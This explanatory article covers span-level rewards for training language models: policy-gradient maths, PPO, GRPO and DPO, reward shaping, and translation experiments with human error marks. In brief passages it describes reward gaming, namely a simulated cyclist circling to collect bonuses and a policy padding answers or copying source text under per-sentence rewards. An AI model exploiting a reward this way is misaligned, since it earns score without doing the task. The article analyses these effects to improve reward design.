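# Span-level rewards from localized critiques and error annotations

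## What it means to reward parts of an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. After a model has learned to continue ordinary text, its developers usually train it further on feedback. People or other programs judge its answers, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. This judgement is mostly a single score for the whole answer. Span-level rewards instead score particular spans, which are runs of consecutive tokens anywhere from one word to several sentences long, so that training penalizes a mistake without penalizing the rest of an otherwise good answer.

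The sentence "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" is partly right. Curie won two, in 1903 and 1911, but the second was in chemistry. A reviewer limited to a single score can only mark down the whole sentence, but underlining "both in physics" also shows where the error is. How a training algorithm can use that underlining depends on methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

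### Reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning treats the writing of an answer as a series of choices. At each step the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the following state is the same text with that token added. The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, which is how the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it:

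$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Because of the sum, a change to the probability of an answer is always a set of changes to individual tokens. The policy gradient, the basic update rule, gives each of those changes a weight. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes its general form as

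$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $J$ is the average reward and the term after $\Psi_t$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make token $y_t$ more likely. A positive weight $\Psi_t$ makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. The debate over span-level rewards is largely a debate about what to put in place of $\Psi_t$. The simplest option is to put the total reward of the answer at every position.

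That reward has to come from somewhere, and training involves far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore collect human judgements on a smaller set and train a reward model to predict them. The judgements are usually preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one labelled better than the other. The reward model $r$ learns by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

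where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. (For sums and other questions with a checkable result, a program that compares the result with the known solution can do the job instead.) Either way the outcome is a sequence-level reward, one number for the whole answer. It usually sits on a special end-of-sequence token, which the model produces after its last word, and every other token gets zero.

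A raw reward makes a noisy weight, since 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and mediocre on an easy one. A value function $V$ supplies the standard of comparison. It estimates the reward still to come, given the text so far, and in practice it is often another copy of the language model with a numerical output. The advantage of a token is then how much better things went than the value function predicted:

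$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with $r_t$ the reward on token $t$ and $s_t$ the text before it. Implementations usually average this over several steps ahead.

Reward models are also imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, and a policy that trains against one for long enough can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its name is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. In the version that subtracts it from the reward, token $t$ loses

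$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength. Many recipes for training reasoning models now leave the penalty out, Lambert notes. Where it is present, though, every token already has a reward of its own, so an algorithm of this kind can accept span-level rewards without any new parts.

Three algorithms recur in this field. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a value function and limits how far each update can go. It maximizes

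$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20% likelier, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once it has become 20% less likely.

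Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards, so that answer $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

for a group of $G$ answers, and every token in the answer gets that same number.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without sampling new answers during training. It works on the preference pairs themselves. Let $h(y)$ be the log-probability of answer $y$ under the current policy minus its log-probability under the starting model, a difference that is again a sum over tokens. DPO minimizes

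$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big)$$

which widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, relative to where the starting model had them.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a policy answers a question about Curie's prizes four times. Three answers are right and get a reward of 0. The fourth is the false sentence and gets −1. The mean is −0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.5 and the false one −1.5. Every token in the false sentence gets the same advantage of −1.5, including both "Marie" and "physics".

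This does little harm here, because comparing the answers isolates the error even though nobody marked it. If all four answers open with "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", then "Marie" gets +0.5 three times and −1.5 once, which cancel out (ignoring adjustments for length). "Both" appears only in the false answer, so training only lowers its probability.

Long answers rarely share this much wording. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts the typical length at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. If three tokens out of 500 contain the error, the other 497 take the same penalty. Few of them will recur word for word in the better answers, so their penalties cancel only on average, over a great many samples. Working out which tokens made an answer good or bad is the problem of credit assignment, and giving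 every token equal credit is the bluntest solution. Zhang calls it "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories". It can work for long ones too. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, and the model's answers average some 23,000 tokens on one competition set. The argument for span-level rewards therefore has to be that whole-answer scores waste information and that this waste hurts training.

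A value function can also locate an error from one final score. Suppose it predicts −0.25 for the Curie sentence up to "Prizes", because one continuation in four turns out false. After "both", few true endings remain ("both in the sciences" would be one), and an accurate value function might fall to −0.9. After "physics" it reaches −1. By the formula above, the six opening words then have an advantage of 0, "both" has −0.65, "in" has 0, "physics" has −0.1 and the end token has 0. These token-level scores require no annotation, but the value function must first learn its predictions from whole-answer scores, and Lambert writes that research has not settled on best practices for training one from a language model.

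A single score doesn't show what kind of error an answer contains, or where it is. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which annotators struggled to compare the overall quality of answers that mixed several faults. If one answer rambles and the other has a wrong date, a preference label records which one the annotator preferred but not why.

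Process reward models also score parts of an answer, but each part is a step in a chain of reasoning, such as a line of a worked solution. A span can be any run of tokens in any kind of text.

### From a mark to an update

Every method for rewarding spans must specify who or what marks the span, how to convert the mark into a number, and how to use that number in the training update.

The most direct way to point to an error is with an error annotation, in which a person marks the wrong span and often labels it with an error type or a severity. An automatic detector, such as a fact checker, can mark the span instead. A revision points to the error less directly. Someone rewrites the sentence as "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, one in physics and one in chemistry", and a program compares the two versions. The program marks "both", which the revision replaced with "one". It does not mark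 "physics", because "in physics" is also in the revision, and it cannot mark the four words missing from the end, because they are not in the original. A reader may well mark "physics" as the error instead, and either choice is reasonable.

A critique is feedback in ordinary language, such as "She did win two Nobel Prizes, but only the first was in physics; the second was in chemistry." This explains the error and credits the correct part. A person or program must still match the critique to the answer, marking "won two Nobel Prizes" as good and "both in physics" as bad.

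Another approach uses no marks and calculates each token's share of the whole-answer score. According to *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026), more research infers token rewards from preferences between whole answers than collects denser feedback directly.

A policy in training keeps producing new answers that nobody has annotated. Whatever the source of the marks, developers must either use an automatic marking method efficient enough to run on each new answer, or train a reward model on the existing marks to predict where marks would fall in new text.

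Turning a mark into a number means choosing its sign, size and position. Each row of the table is a reward vector. The table treats each word of the Curie sentence as one token, adds the end token, and leaves out the KL penalty.

| Feedback | Marie | Curie | won | two | Nobel | Prizes, | both | in | physics | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer: −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
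| "both in physics": −1 on each token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "both in physics": −1 on its last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "physics" alone: −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical because putting the reward on a span's last token, as Wu and colleagues do, makes the span's start irrelevant to the vector. This is convenient if annotators disagree about where the span starts, but it loses information if the start was the informative part. Putting −1 on each token preserves the boundaries, but the penalty then grows with the length of the underlining. The same mistake gets −3 if the annotator underlines the phrase and −1 if they underline the single word. A designer can divide the penalty by the span's length or scale it by severity, but either choice adds a judgment that the annotator didn't make.

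How the numbers enter the update can undo much of this care. If the numbers in the table serve directly as the weights $\Psi_t$, the update directly raises or lowers the probability of only the marked tokens. A standard policy gradient more often weights each token by the sum of its own reward and all the reward after it, because early choices affect later ones. Under that rule, a −1 on "physics" becomes −1 for all nine words, nearly the same as the whole-answer score produces. With −1 on each token of "both in physics", the first seven words get −3, "in" gets −2 and "physics" gets −1, so "Marie" is penalized more than the final word of the error. A value function corrects for this, to the extent that it is accurate, by subtracting whatever penalty was already predictable. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. It assigns each token +1, 0 or −1 based on spans from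 a critique, and PPO computes its advantages from those rewards.

GRPO has no value function to subtract. Lambert explains that when each step of an answer has its own score, GRPO gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that follow. DPO doesn't take a reward as input, so a mark can only affect training by weighting some of the token terms in DPO's sum or by influencing which pairs are chosen. Pairing the false Curie sentence with its revision already helps locate the error. The first six words are the same in both versions and have the same probability in each, so they cancel out of the difference, and the update begins where one version has "both" and the other has "one".

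## What theory says a span reward changes

Replacing one score with several can make each update a better or worse estimate of the direction of improvement. It can also change which answers training favors. Developers usually want only the better estimate, but some span rewards change the training goal as well.

### Rewarding a token for itself or for what follows

With a single final reward $R(y)$, every token has the same weight in the policy gradient:

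$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\, g_t\right], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With a reward $r_t$ on each token, the usual weight is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, called the return:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k\Big)\, g_t\right]$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list both the total reward and the return among the valid choices for the weight $\Psi_t$. Earlier rewards can drop out because token $t$ had no influence on them. Formally, any weight $b$ that does not depend on the choice of token $t$ contributes nothing on average. Summing over every possible token $v$ gives

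$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Weighting each token by its own reward alone, so that $\Psi_t = r_t$, does not give the gradient of the total reward, because it ignores any effect a token has on the rewards of other tokens. Wang and colleagues define their "natural language gradient" with this weighting, although their training algorithm also counts later rewards.

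The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward $l$ tokens ahead by $\gamma^l$, so $\gamma = 1$ gives the full return and $\gamma = 0$ gives own-token weighting. Values in between give less weight to rewards further ahead.

Annotators read the whole answer before they mark anything, so the reward on a token can depend on tokens that come after it. Suppose an annotator underlines "both" in the Curie sentence because "physics" comes later. The −1 is then placed on "both", and the return for "physics" is 0. But the choice of "physics" affected that reward, since the annotator would not have marked "both in the sciences". The proof above no longer applies, and the update is biased. Placing the reward on a span's last token avoids this problem within the span, but not when the fault depends on text after the span.

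### How much noise the marks remove

A token's weight is noisy because it includes random variation in the scores of other tokens. Suppose an answer has ten sentences whose scores vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. If the only reward is the sum of the ten scores, every token's weight has variance $10\sigma^2$. If each sentence gets its own reward and a token's weight is the sum of the rewards from its sentence onward, the variance falls steadily from $10\sigma^2$ in the first sentence to $\sigma^2$ in the last, with an average of $5.5\sigma^2$. Knowing where the errors are therefore cuts the average variance by nearly half, but doesn't reduce it in the first sentence.

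Giving each token only its own sentence's score would cut the variance to $\sigma^2$ everywhere, but it would introduce bias. More samples reduce noise but not bias, and Schulman and colleagues warn that a biased method can converge to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

Their compromise, generalized advantage estimation, is the version of averaging over several steps that PPO implementations normally use:

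$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A second parameter, $\lambda$, sets how far ahead to look. Contributions fade beyond roughly $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ tokens, which is 20 tokens when $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. A $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even if the value function is accurate, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 biases it only if the value function is inaccurate.

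A short window should lose less when feedback arrives close to its cause. Wu and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 for each kind of reward. In both of their experiments, they settled on 0.99 for whole-answer rewards and 0.95 for span-level ones. This matches the theory's prediction, but it is only weak evidence because they varied other settings in the same search.

This assumes that the sentence scores are right. If a reward model makes an independent error with variance $\tau^2$ in each score, the errors in ten sentence scores have a total variance of $10\tau^2$, compared with $\tau^2$ for one whole-answer score. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern about methods that split a whole-answer preference into token rewards. They argue that the finer the split, the more it can amplify noise in the original preference, and they use sentences as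 an intermediate unit.

### Dense rewards that leave the goal alone

Long before language models, reinforcement learning researchers were adding intermediate rewards to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can teach the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same name, describes an attempt to train a simulated cyclist. The designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

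In the lecture's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of +100. If each step in the right direction also gets a bonus of 3, a step forward is worth +2 and a step back is still worth −1. The cyclist then gains 1 by riding forward and back, and can repeat this without limit.

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and let the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

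$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Now a step back loses the bonus that the step forward earned. The round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Whatever numbers the designer chooses for $\Phi$, the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer can assume something more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

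For text, the proof is short. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards over a whole answer are a chain of differences in which everything but the ends cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

Here $s_1$ is the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished answer. If the finished answer has zero potential, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, which is the same for every answer to that prompt and so cannot change their ranking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the only condition on $\Phi$ in tasks of finite length is that it be zero at the end. Without this condition, the shaping would add a bonus that differed between answers.

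Wu and colleagues' experiment on reducing toxic language used a reward of this kind. An automatic toxicity scorer rates the text so far from 0 to 1, and each sentence receives the drop in the score from the previous prefix to the new one. If $c_j$ is the score after sentence $j$ and there are $n$ sentences, the rewards add up to

$$(c_0 - c_1) + (c_1 - c_2) + \dots + (c_{n-1} - c_n) = c_0 - c_n$$

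Suppose the toxicity score is 0.1 at the start, 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are 0, −0.6 and +0.1, which total −0.5. The whole-answer reward in the same experiment is $1 - c_n$, here 0.4. The two rewards differ by 0.9 for every answer to this prompt, so they rank the answers the same way. The model learned faster from the sentence rewards, which must be due to their timing or to the training settings, which Wu and colleagues tuned separately for each reward, rather than to a better definition of toxicity.

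A KL penalty does not upset this result. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a corresponding result for potential-based shaping in finite tasks where each action has only one possible outcome, as adding a token to a text does.

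The guarantee is less straightforward if the scorer keeps learning. *Length Value Model* (2026), which considers using a model of answer length as a potential, recommends freezing that model because the standard proof does not directly cover a potential that changes alongside the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that changing potentials are safe. However, that proof covers potentials with a particular structure, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it does not justify arbitrary bonuses that vary over time. For span rewards, the practical rule is to score all prefixes of an answer with the same version of the scorer, so that the differences still cancel.

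If shaping does not change the goal, it can only help by making the goal easier to learn. Schulman and colleagues show that shaping leaves the true advantage of every action unchanged, for any policy, so a policy with a perfect value function would gain nothing from receiving the same total reward earlier. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as starting with value estimates that already include the potential. Sentence rewards of this kind therefore give a head start to a value function that does not yet predict where answers go wrong.

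### Rewards that pay for length

A fixed reward for each correct segment is different. For question answering, Wu and colleagues give +1 to each sentence that their factuality model considers free of errors and −1 to each of the others. These rewards do not add up to any score that the answer already had. They define a new goal, and the number of sentences is part of it. Consider some answers of two and four sentences under this rule and two alternatives:

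| Answer | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong | 0 if correct, −1 if wrong | Average of +1s and −1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 correct | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 correct, 1 wrong | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 correct, 1 wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Under the first rule, adding two correct sentences to a correct two-sentence answer doubles its reward, even if the question needed only two. A four-sentence answer with one wrong sentence gets the same reward as a flawless two-sentence answer. A sentence that is correct with probability $p$ adds $2p - 1$ on average, so writing more raises the expected reward as long as each new sentence is more likely right than wrong. A language model can't collect reward by returning to an earlier state, because each token makes the text longer, but it can collect reward by padding its answer.

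The size of this incentive depends on the other terms. Wu and colleagues multiply the factuality reward by 0.5, so two extra correct sentences add 1 to the total. They also use a KL penalty of strength 0.3. If factuality were the only reward, the formula for the best policy implies that the odds of the four-sentence answer against the two-sentence one would rise by a factor of $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28, relative to the starting model.

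The relevance reward has the opposite effect. It splits each sentence at commas and semicolons and gives each part +1 or −1, with a weight of 0.3. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas or semicolons still earns $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ if the factuality model passes it. With one comma, it has two irrelevant parts and earns $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$.

When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from about 102 to 179, and the policy copied large amounts of text from the source passages. When they removed the factuality reward instead, length fell to 78. Both changes fit the arithmetic, but they do not isolate the effect of rewarding each sentence, because a third reward, for including all the needed information, was active in both runs and also encourages copying.

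If errors are penalized but correct sentences earn nothing, padding doesn't raise an answer's score, but no answer can score higher than an empty one. Schulman and colleagues faced the same problem with simulated walking robots. They added a small constant reward for every time step because the robots might otherwise have learned to end each trial as quickly as possible to avoid penalties.

Averaging over sentences removes the direct incentive to make answers longer or shorter. A policy can still dilute a mistake, since an answer with one wrong sentence out of two scores 0, and adding two correct sentences raises its score to 0.5. Each of these rules implies a view of how long an answer should be, and the marks do not determine which view is right.

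### Do token rewards strengthen early credit?

Wang and colleagues offer another theoretical argument for token-level rewards, based on discounting. They compare a better answer with a worse one and write $\Delta r_k$ for the difference in reward at token $k$. Holding the value function and the KL terms constant, they get these differences in advantage at token $t$:

$$\Delta A_t^{\text{token}} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\, \Delta r_k, \qquad \Delta A_t^{\text{end}} = (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t} \sum_{k=t}^{T} \Delta r_k$$

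The expression on the right discounts the whole difference from the end back to token $t$, while the one on the left discounts each part only from where it occurred. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, a difference 20 tokens before the end counts $0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$ times as much on the left as on the right. Wang and colleagues conclude that token-level feedback is nearly three times as effective for early credit assignment.

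The arithmetic is correct, but the factor depends on $\gamma\lambda$, which the developer chooses. When $\gamma\lambda = 1$, both expressions reduce to the sum of the differences and the factor is 1. When $\gamma\lambda = 0.99$, the factor is about 1.2. Comparing both kinds of reward at 0.95 puts the end-of-sequence reward at a disadvantage, because a developer with only a final score could choose a longer window, as Wu and colleagues did.

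Holding the value function constant matters even more. With $\gamma = 1$, an accurate value function drops at the token where the answer goes wrong, even if the penalty arrives 20 tokens later. Schulman and colleagues describe this as turning a delayed response into an immediate one. The factor of 2.8 applies when the value function has learned nothing about the difference between the two answers, which may be close to the truth early in training.

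Wang and colleagues also state a general inequality: the token-level difference is the larger one whenever any reward difference before the last token is positive. This fails when the signs are mixed. Take three tokens with differences of −2, +1 and +2, and look at the first token with $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$:

$$\Delta A_1^{\text{token}} = -2 + 0.95 \cdot 1 + 0.95^2 \cdot 2 = 0.755$$

$$\Delta A_1^{\text{end}} = 0.95^2 \cdot (-2 + 1 + 2) = 0.9025$$

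The inequality holds if none of the differences before the last token is negative and at least one is positive. Otherwise, the two kinds of reward can even give advantages of opposite sign. With differences of −2, 0 and +2.1, the end-of-sequence reward gives the opening of the better answer a small advantage (+0.09), while token-level rewards give it a small disadvantage (−0.10). Which result is preferable depends on whether the weak opening helped to produce the strong ending, which discounting does not measure.

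With λ = 0.95 in generalized advantage estimation, a final reward 100 tokens away reaches an early token at 0.6% of its size unless the value function passes the signal back. Span rewards along the way let a developer keep this setting, with its lower noise, and still get a signal to the early part of a long answer.

### Faults without a place, and faults with an earlier cause

A span annotation can only mark text that is in the response, so it cannot mark an omission. For example, if someone asks which Nobel Prizes Curie won, the answer "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" is true but leaves out her prize in chemistry.

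Missing information is a common fault. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering data, annotators judged that 75% of the answers lacked information that the source passages contained. The annotators could mark the relevant sentences in the passages, but there was no span to mark in the answer, so Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model to score the completeness of the whole answer.

Wang and colleagues' method has to penalize words in the answer, even when the fault is an omission. In one of their examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's fear that a manuscript may be rejected, and the "poor spans" are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Their instructions allow this, because a poor span can be a phrase that more important content should replace. The penalty makes those phrases less likely but carries no information about rejection. To learn to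 include the missing point, the policy has to produce it by chance in another answer and receive a reward for it there.

An omission has no location in the output, so the closest substitute is the end token, where the model stopped too soon. Penalizing only that token teaches the policy to keep writing without teaching it what to add, which brings back the incentive to pad.

Other errors can be located in a specific span, but an earlier choice by the policy had already led to them. Suppose that after "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes," a policy writes "both" half the time and "one" half the time. After "one" it always finishes correctly. After "both in" it writes "physics" 80% of the time and "chemistry" 20% of the time, and either word makes the sentence false. An annotator underlines the last word of each false sentence, and that word gets a reward of −1.

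With own-token weighting, training does not change this policy on average. The penalties fall only on the choice between "physics" and "chemistry", and both words get the same −1. As shown earlier, a weight that does not depend on the choice adds nothing to the average update, so the policy keeps writing "both" half the time. With returns, "both" gets −1 and "one" gets 0, so training moves probability to "one".

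One possible shortcut is to put more of the penalty on the start of each marked span. Wang and colleagues tried this with weights that fell from 1 on the first token to 0.1 on the last, and the summaries were worse than with equal weights. Their rule also cut the total reward for a span by nearly half, so the test does not isolate the effect of position. The shortcut also could not have helped with the Curie sentence, because the annotator marked only "physics" and the decision came two words earlier.

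## Experiments in which people mark the errors

The earliest experiments come from machine translation. Correcting a bad translation takes time and skill, while a star rating gives little information about what went wrong. Researchers tested whether quick marks on the good or bad words could replace corrections and ratings.

### Marks on translated words

*Segment-Based Interactive-Predictive Machine Translation* (Domingo, Peris and Casacuberta, 2017) describes a translation program whose user marks the correct parts of a draft. If the draft reads "you should consult your doctor for tests" and the user wants "go to" instead of "consult", they mark "you should" and "your doctor for tests" and type "go". The program keeps the marked segments and translates the rest again.

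These marks affect only the next draft of the same sentence and do not change the translation model, so this is a precursor to training on marks rather than an example of it. A program also simulated the users by comparing each draft with a finished human translation and validating the words that appeared in both, in the same order. For German-to-English medical texts, the simulated users typed 31 words per 100 words of final translation, down from 71 when they had to correct from left to right, but they used the mouse more.

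Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, used such marks for training. Their model maximizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ is a translation that the model produced earlier, and $w_t$ is 1 for a word marked as correct and 0 for any other word. The model learns to repeat the marked words and learns nothing from the rest, although the unmarked words still serve as context for later ones. This is the own-token weighting described earlier, with no negative rewards.

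Petrushkov and colleagues knew of no dataset of human marks, so they also simulated the marks. A program gave a weight of 1 to the longest run of words that a translation shared with a human reference. They took a model trained on general text and trained it further on its own translations of news or online shopping text. The scores below are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference.

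| Feedback on the model's own translations | German–English | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| None: every word has weight 1 | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| One weight per sentence (best version) | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Longest matching chunk | 32.3 | 38.8 |

The model improved even when it was trained on its own translations without any feedback, so the last two rows should be compared to find the effect of marking chunks. Marking adds 0.7 points in one language pair and 2.6 in the other. These gains are close to a best case, because a program with access to the reference translation rarely marks a wrong word as right.

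To test the effect of human error, Petrushkov and colleagues deliberately added mistakes to the marks. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked made almost no difference, because the model lost only a little training data. Marking wrong words as correct did more harm, because it taught the model mistakes. The English–Spanish score fell to 37.2 when a quarter of the marks were on wrong words, and to 35.6 when half were, the same as with no feedback.

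In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) ran the first user study with real marks. Ten students, eight of them studying translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. They highlighted the wrong words in some passages and corrected the text in others. Correcting took about five times as long per sentence as highlighting. The training objective was the one above, except that unmarked words had a weight of +0.5 and marked words −0.5, so training penalized the errors instead of ignoring them.

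| Training data | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks, weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Marks, weights 1 and 0 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Marks reduced to one weight per sentence | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 43.5 |

METEOR also measures overlap with a reference, but gives some credit for synonyms. Training on about 1,000 marked sentences gave BLEU scores as good as training on about 1,000 corrected ones, and better than training on the smaller set of corrections that took similar effort. This is good evidence that marks are efficient feedback.

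The evidence that the position of the marks matters is much weaker. Replacing each sentence's marks with a single weight lowered BLEU by only 0.1 points and METEOR by 0.4. Real marks beat random ones by more, but the random version marked each word with a probability of one half, while the students marked fewer than half of the words, so the two conditions also differ in how many words were marked.

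Location may have helped less here than in the simulation because the students often disagreed about which words to mark, they had no way to mark a missing word, and 1,000 sentences is a small training set. Three bilingual raters also compared translations from the model trained on marks with those from the starting model. When the two translations differed, they preferred the one from the model trained on marks in 43% of cases and the one from the starting model in 36%.

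### Penalizing a span as a unit

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used far more error marks. The Workshop on Machine Translation holds a yearly competition between translation systems, and professional translators mark the errors in the top entries and label each with a type and a severity. Two years of these annotations covered about 28,000 translations from English into German and 31,000 from Chinese into English, with around ten translations of each source text.

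Their method, Training with Annotations, applies one loss to a whole error span:

$$-|w| \log(1 - P), \qquad P = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of each token and $P$ is the probability of the whole span. The weight $|w|$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. Losses of the form $-\log(1-p)$ are called unlikelihood losses because they fall as the text becomes less likely.

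Zhang and colleagues treat the span as a unit because some of its tokens may not be mistakes. In their example, a system writes "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity". The model's vocabulary splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise", and "guise" is the right continuation once the model has written "dis".

The gradients show how the choice of loss affects the two tokens. The table gives the downward push on each token's raw score, the number the model converts into a probability, for assumed probabilities of 0.3 and 0.99. It leaves out the severity weight.

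| Token | Probability | Log-probability with weight −0.5 | Unlikelihood, token by token | Unlikelihood, whole span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dis" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "guise" | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| "dis", later in training | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Token-by-token unlikelihood pushes hardest on "guise", the token that isn't the error. The −0.5 weight that Kreutzer and colleagues used spares "guise", but it pushes harder on "dis" as that token becomes less probable, without ever stopping. The span loss also spares "guise", and it fades once the error has become improbable. However, it works poorly on long spans. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001, so the loss barely penalizes them.

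Outside the error spans, Zhang and colleagues train the model to imitate the tokens before the first error and leave out the correct tokens after it. They reason that those later tokens follow a mistake that the improved model should no longer make. Leaving them out helped greatly in some settings. Petrushkov and colleagues had kept such words, and their model still learned from correct chunks when random words replaced everything around them. The best treatment may therefore depend on the data.

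Zhang and colleagues tested Training with Annotations on a translation model with 602 million parameters and scored its output with two automatic quality metrics. They compared the method with imitating all the translations, imitating only the error-free ones, and DPO on pairs ranked by total error severity. It was significantly better than every alternative for English–German and always in the leading group for Chinese–English.

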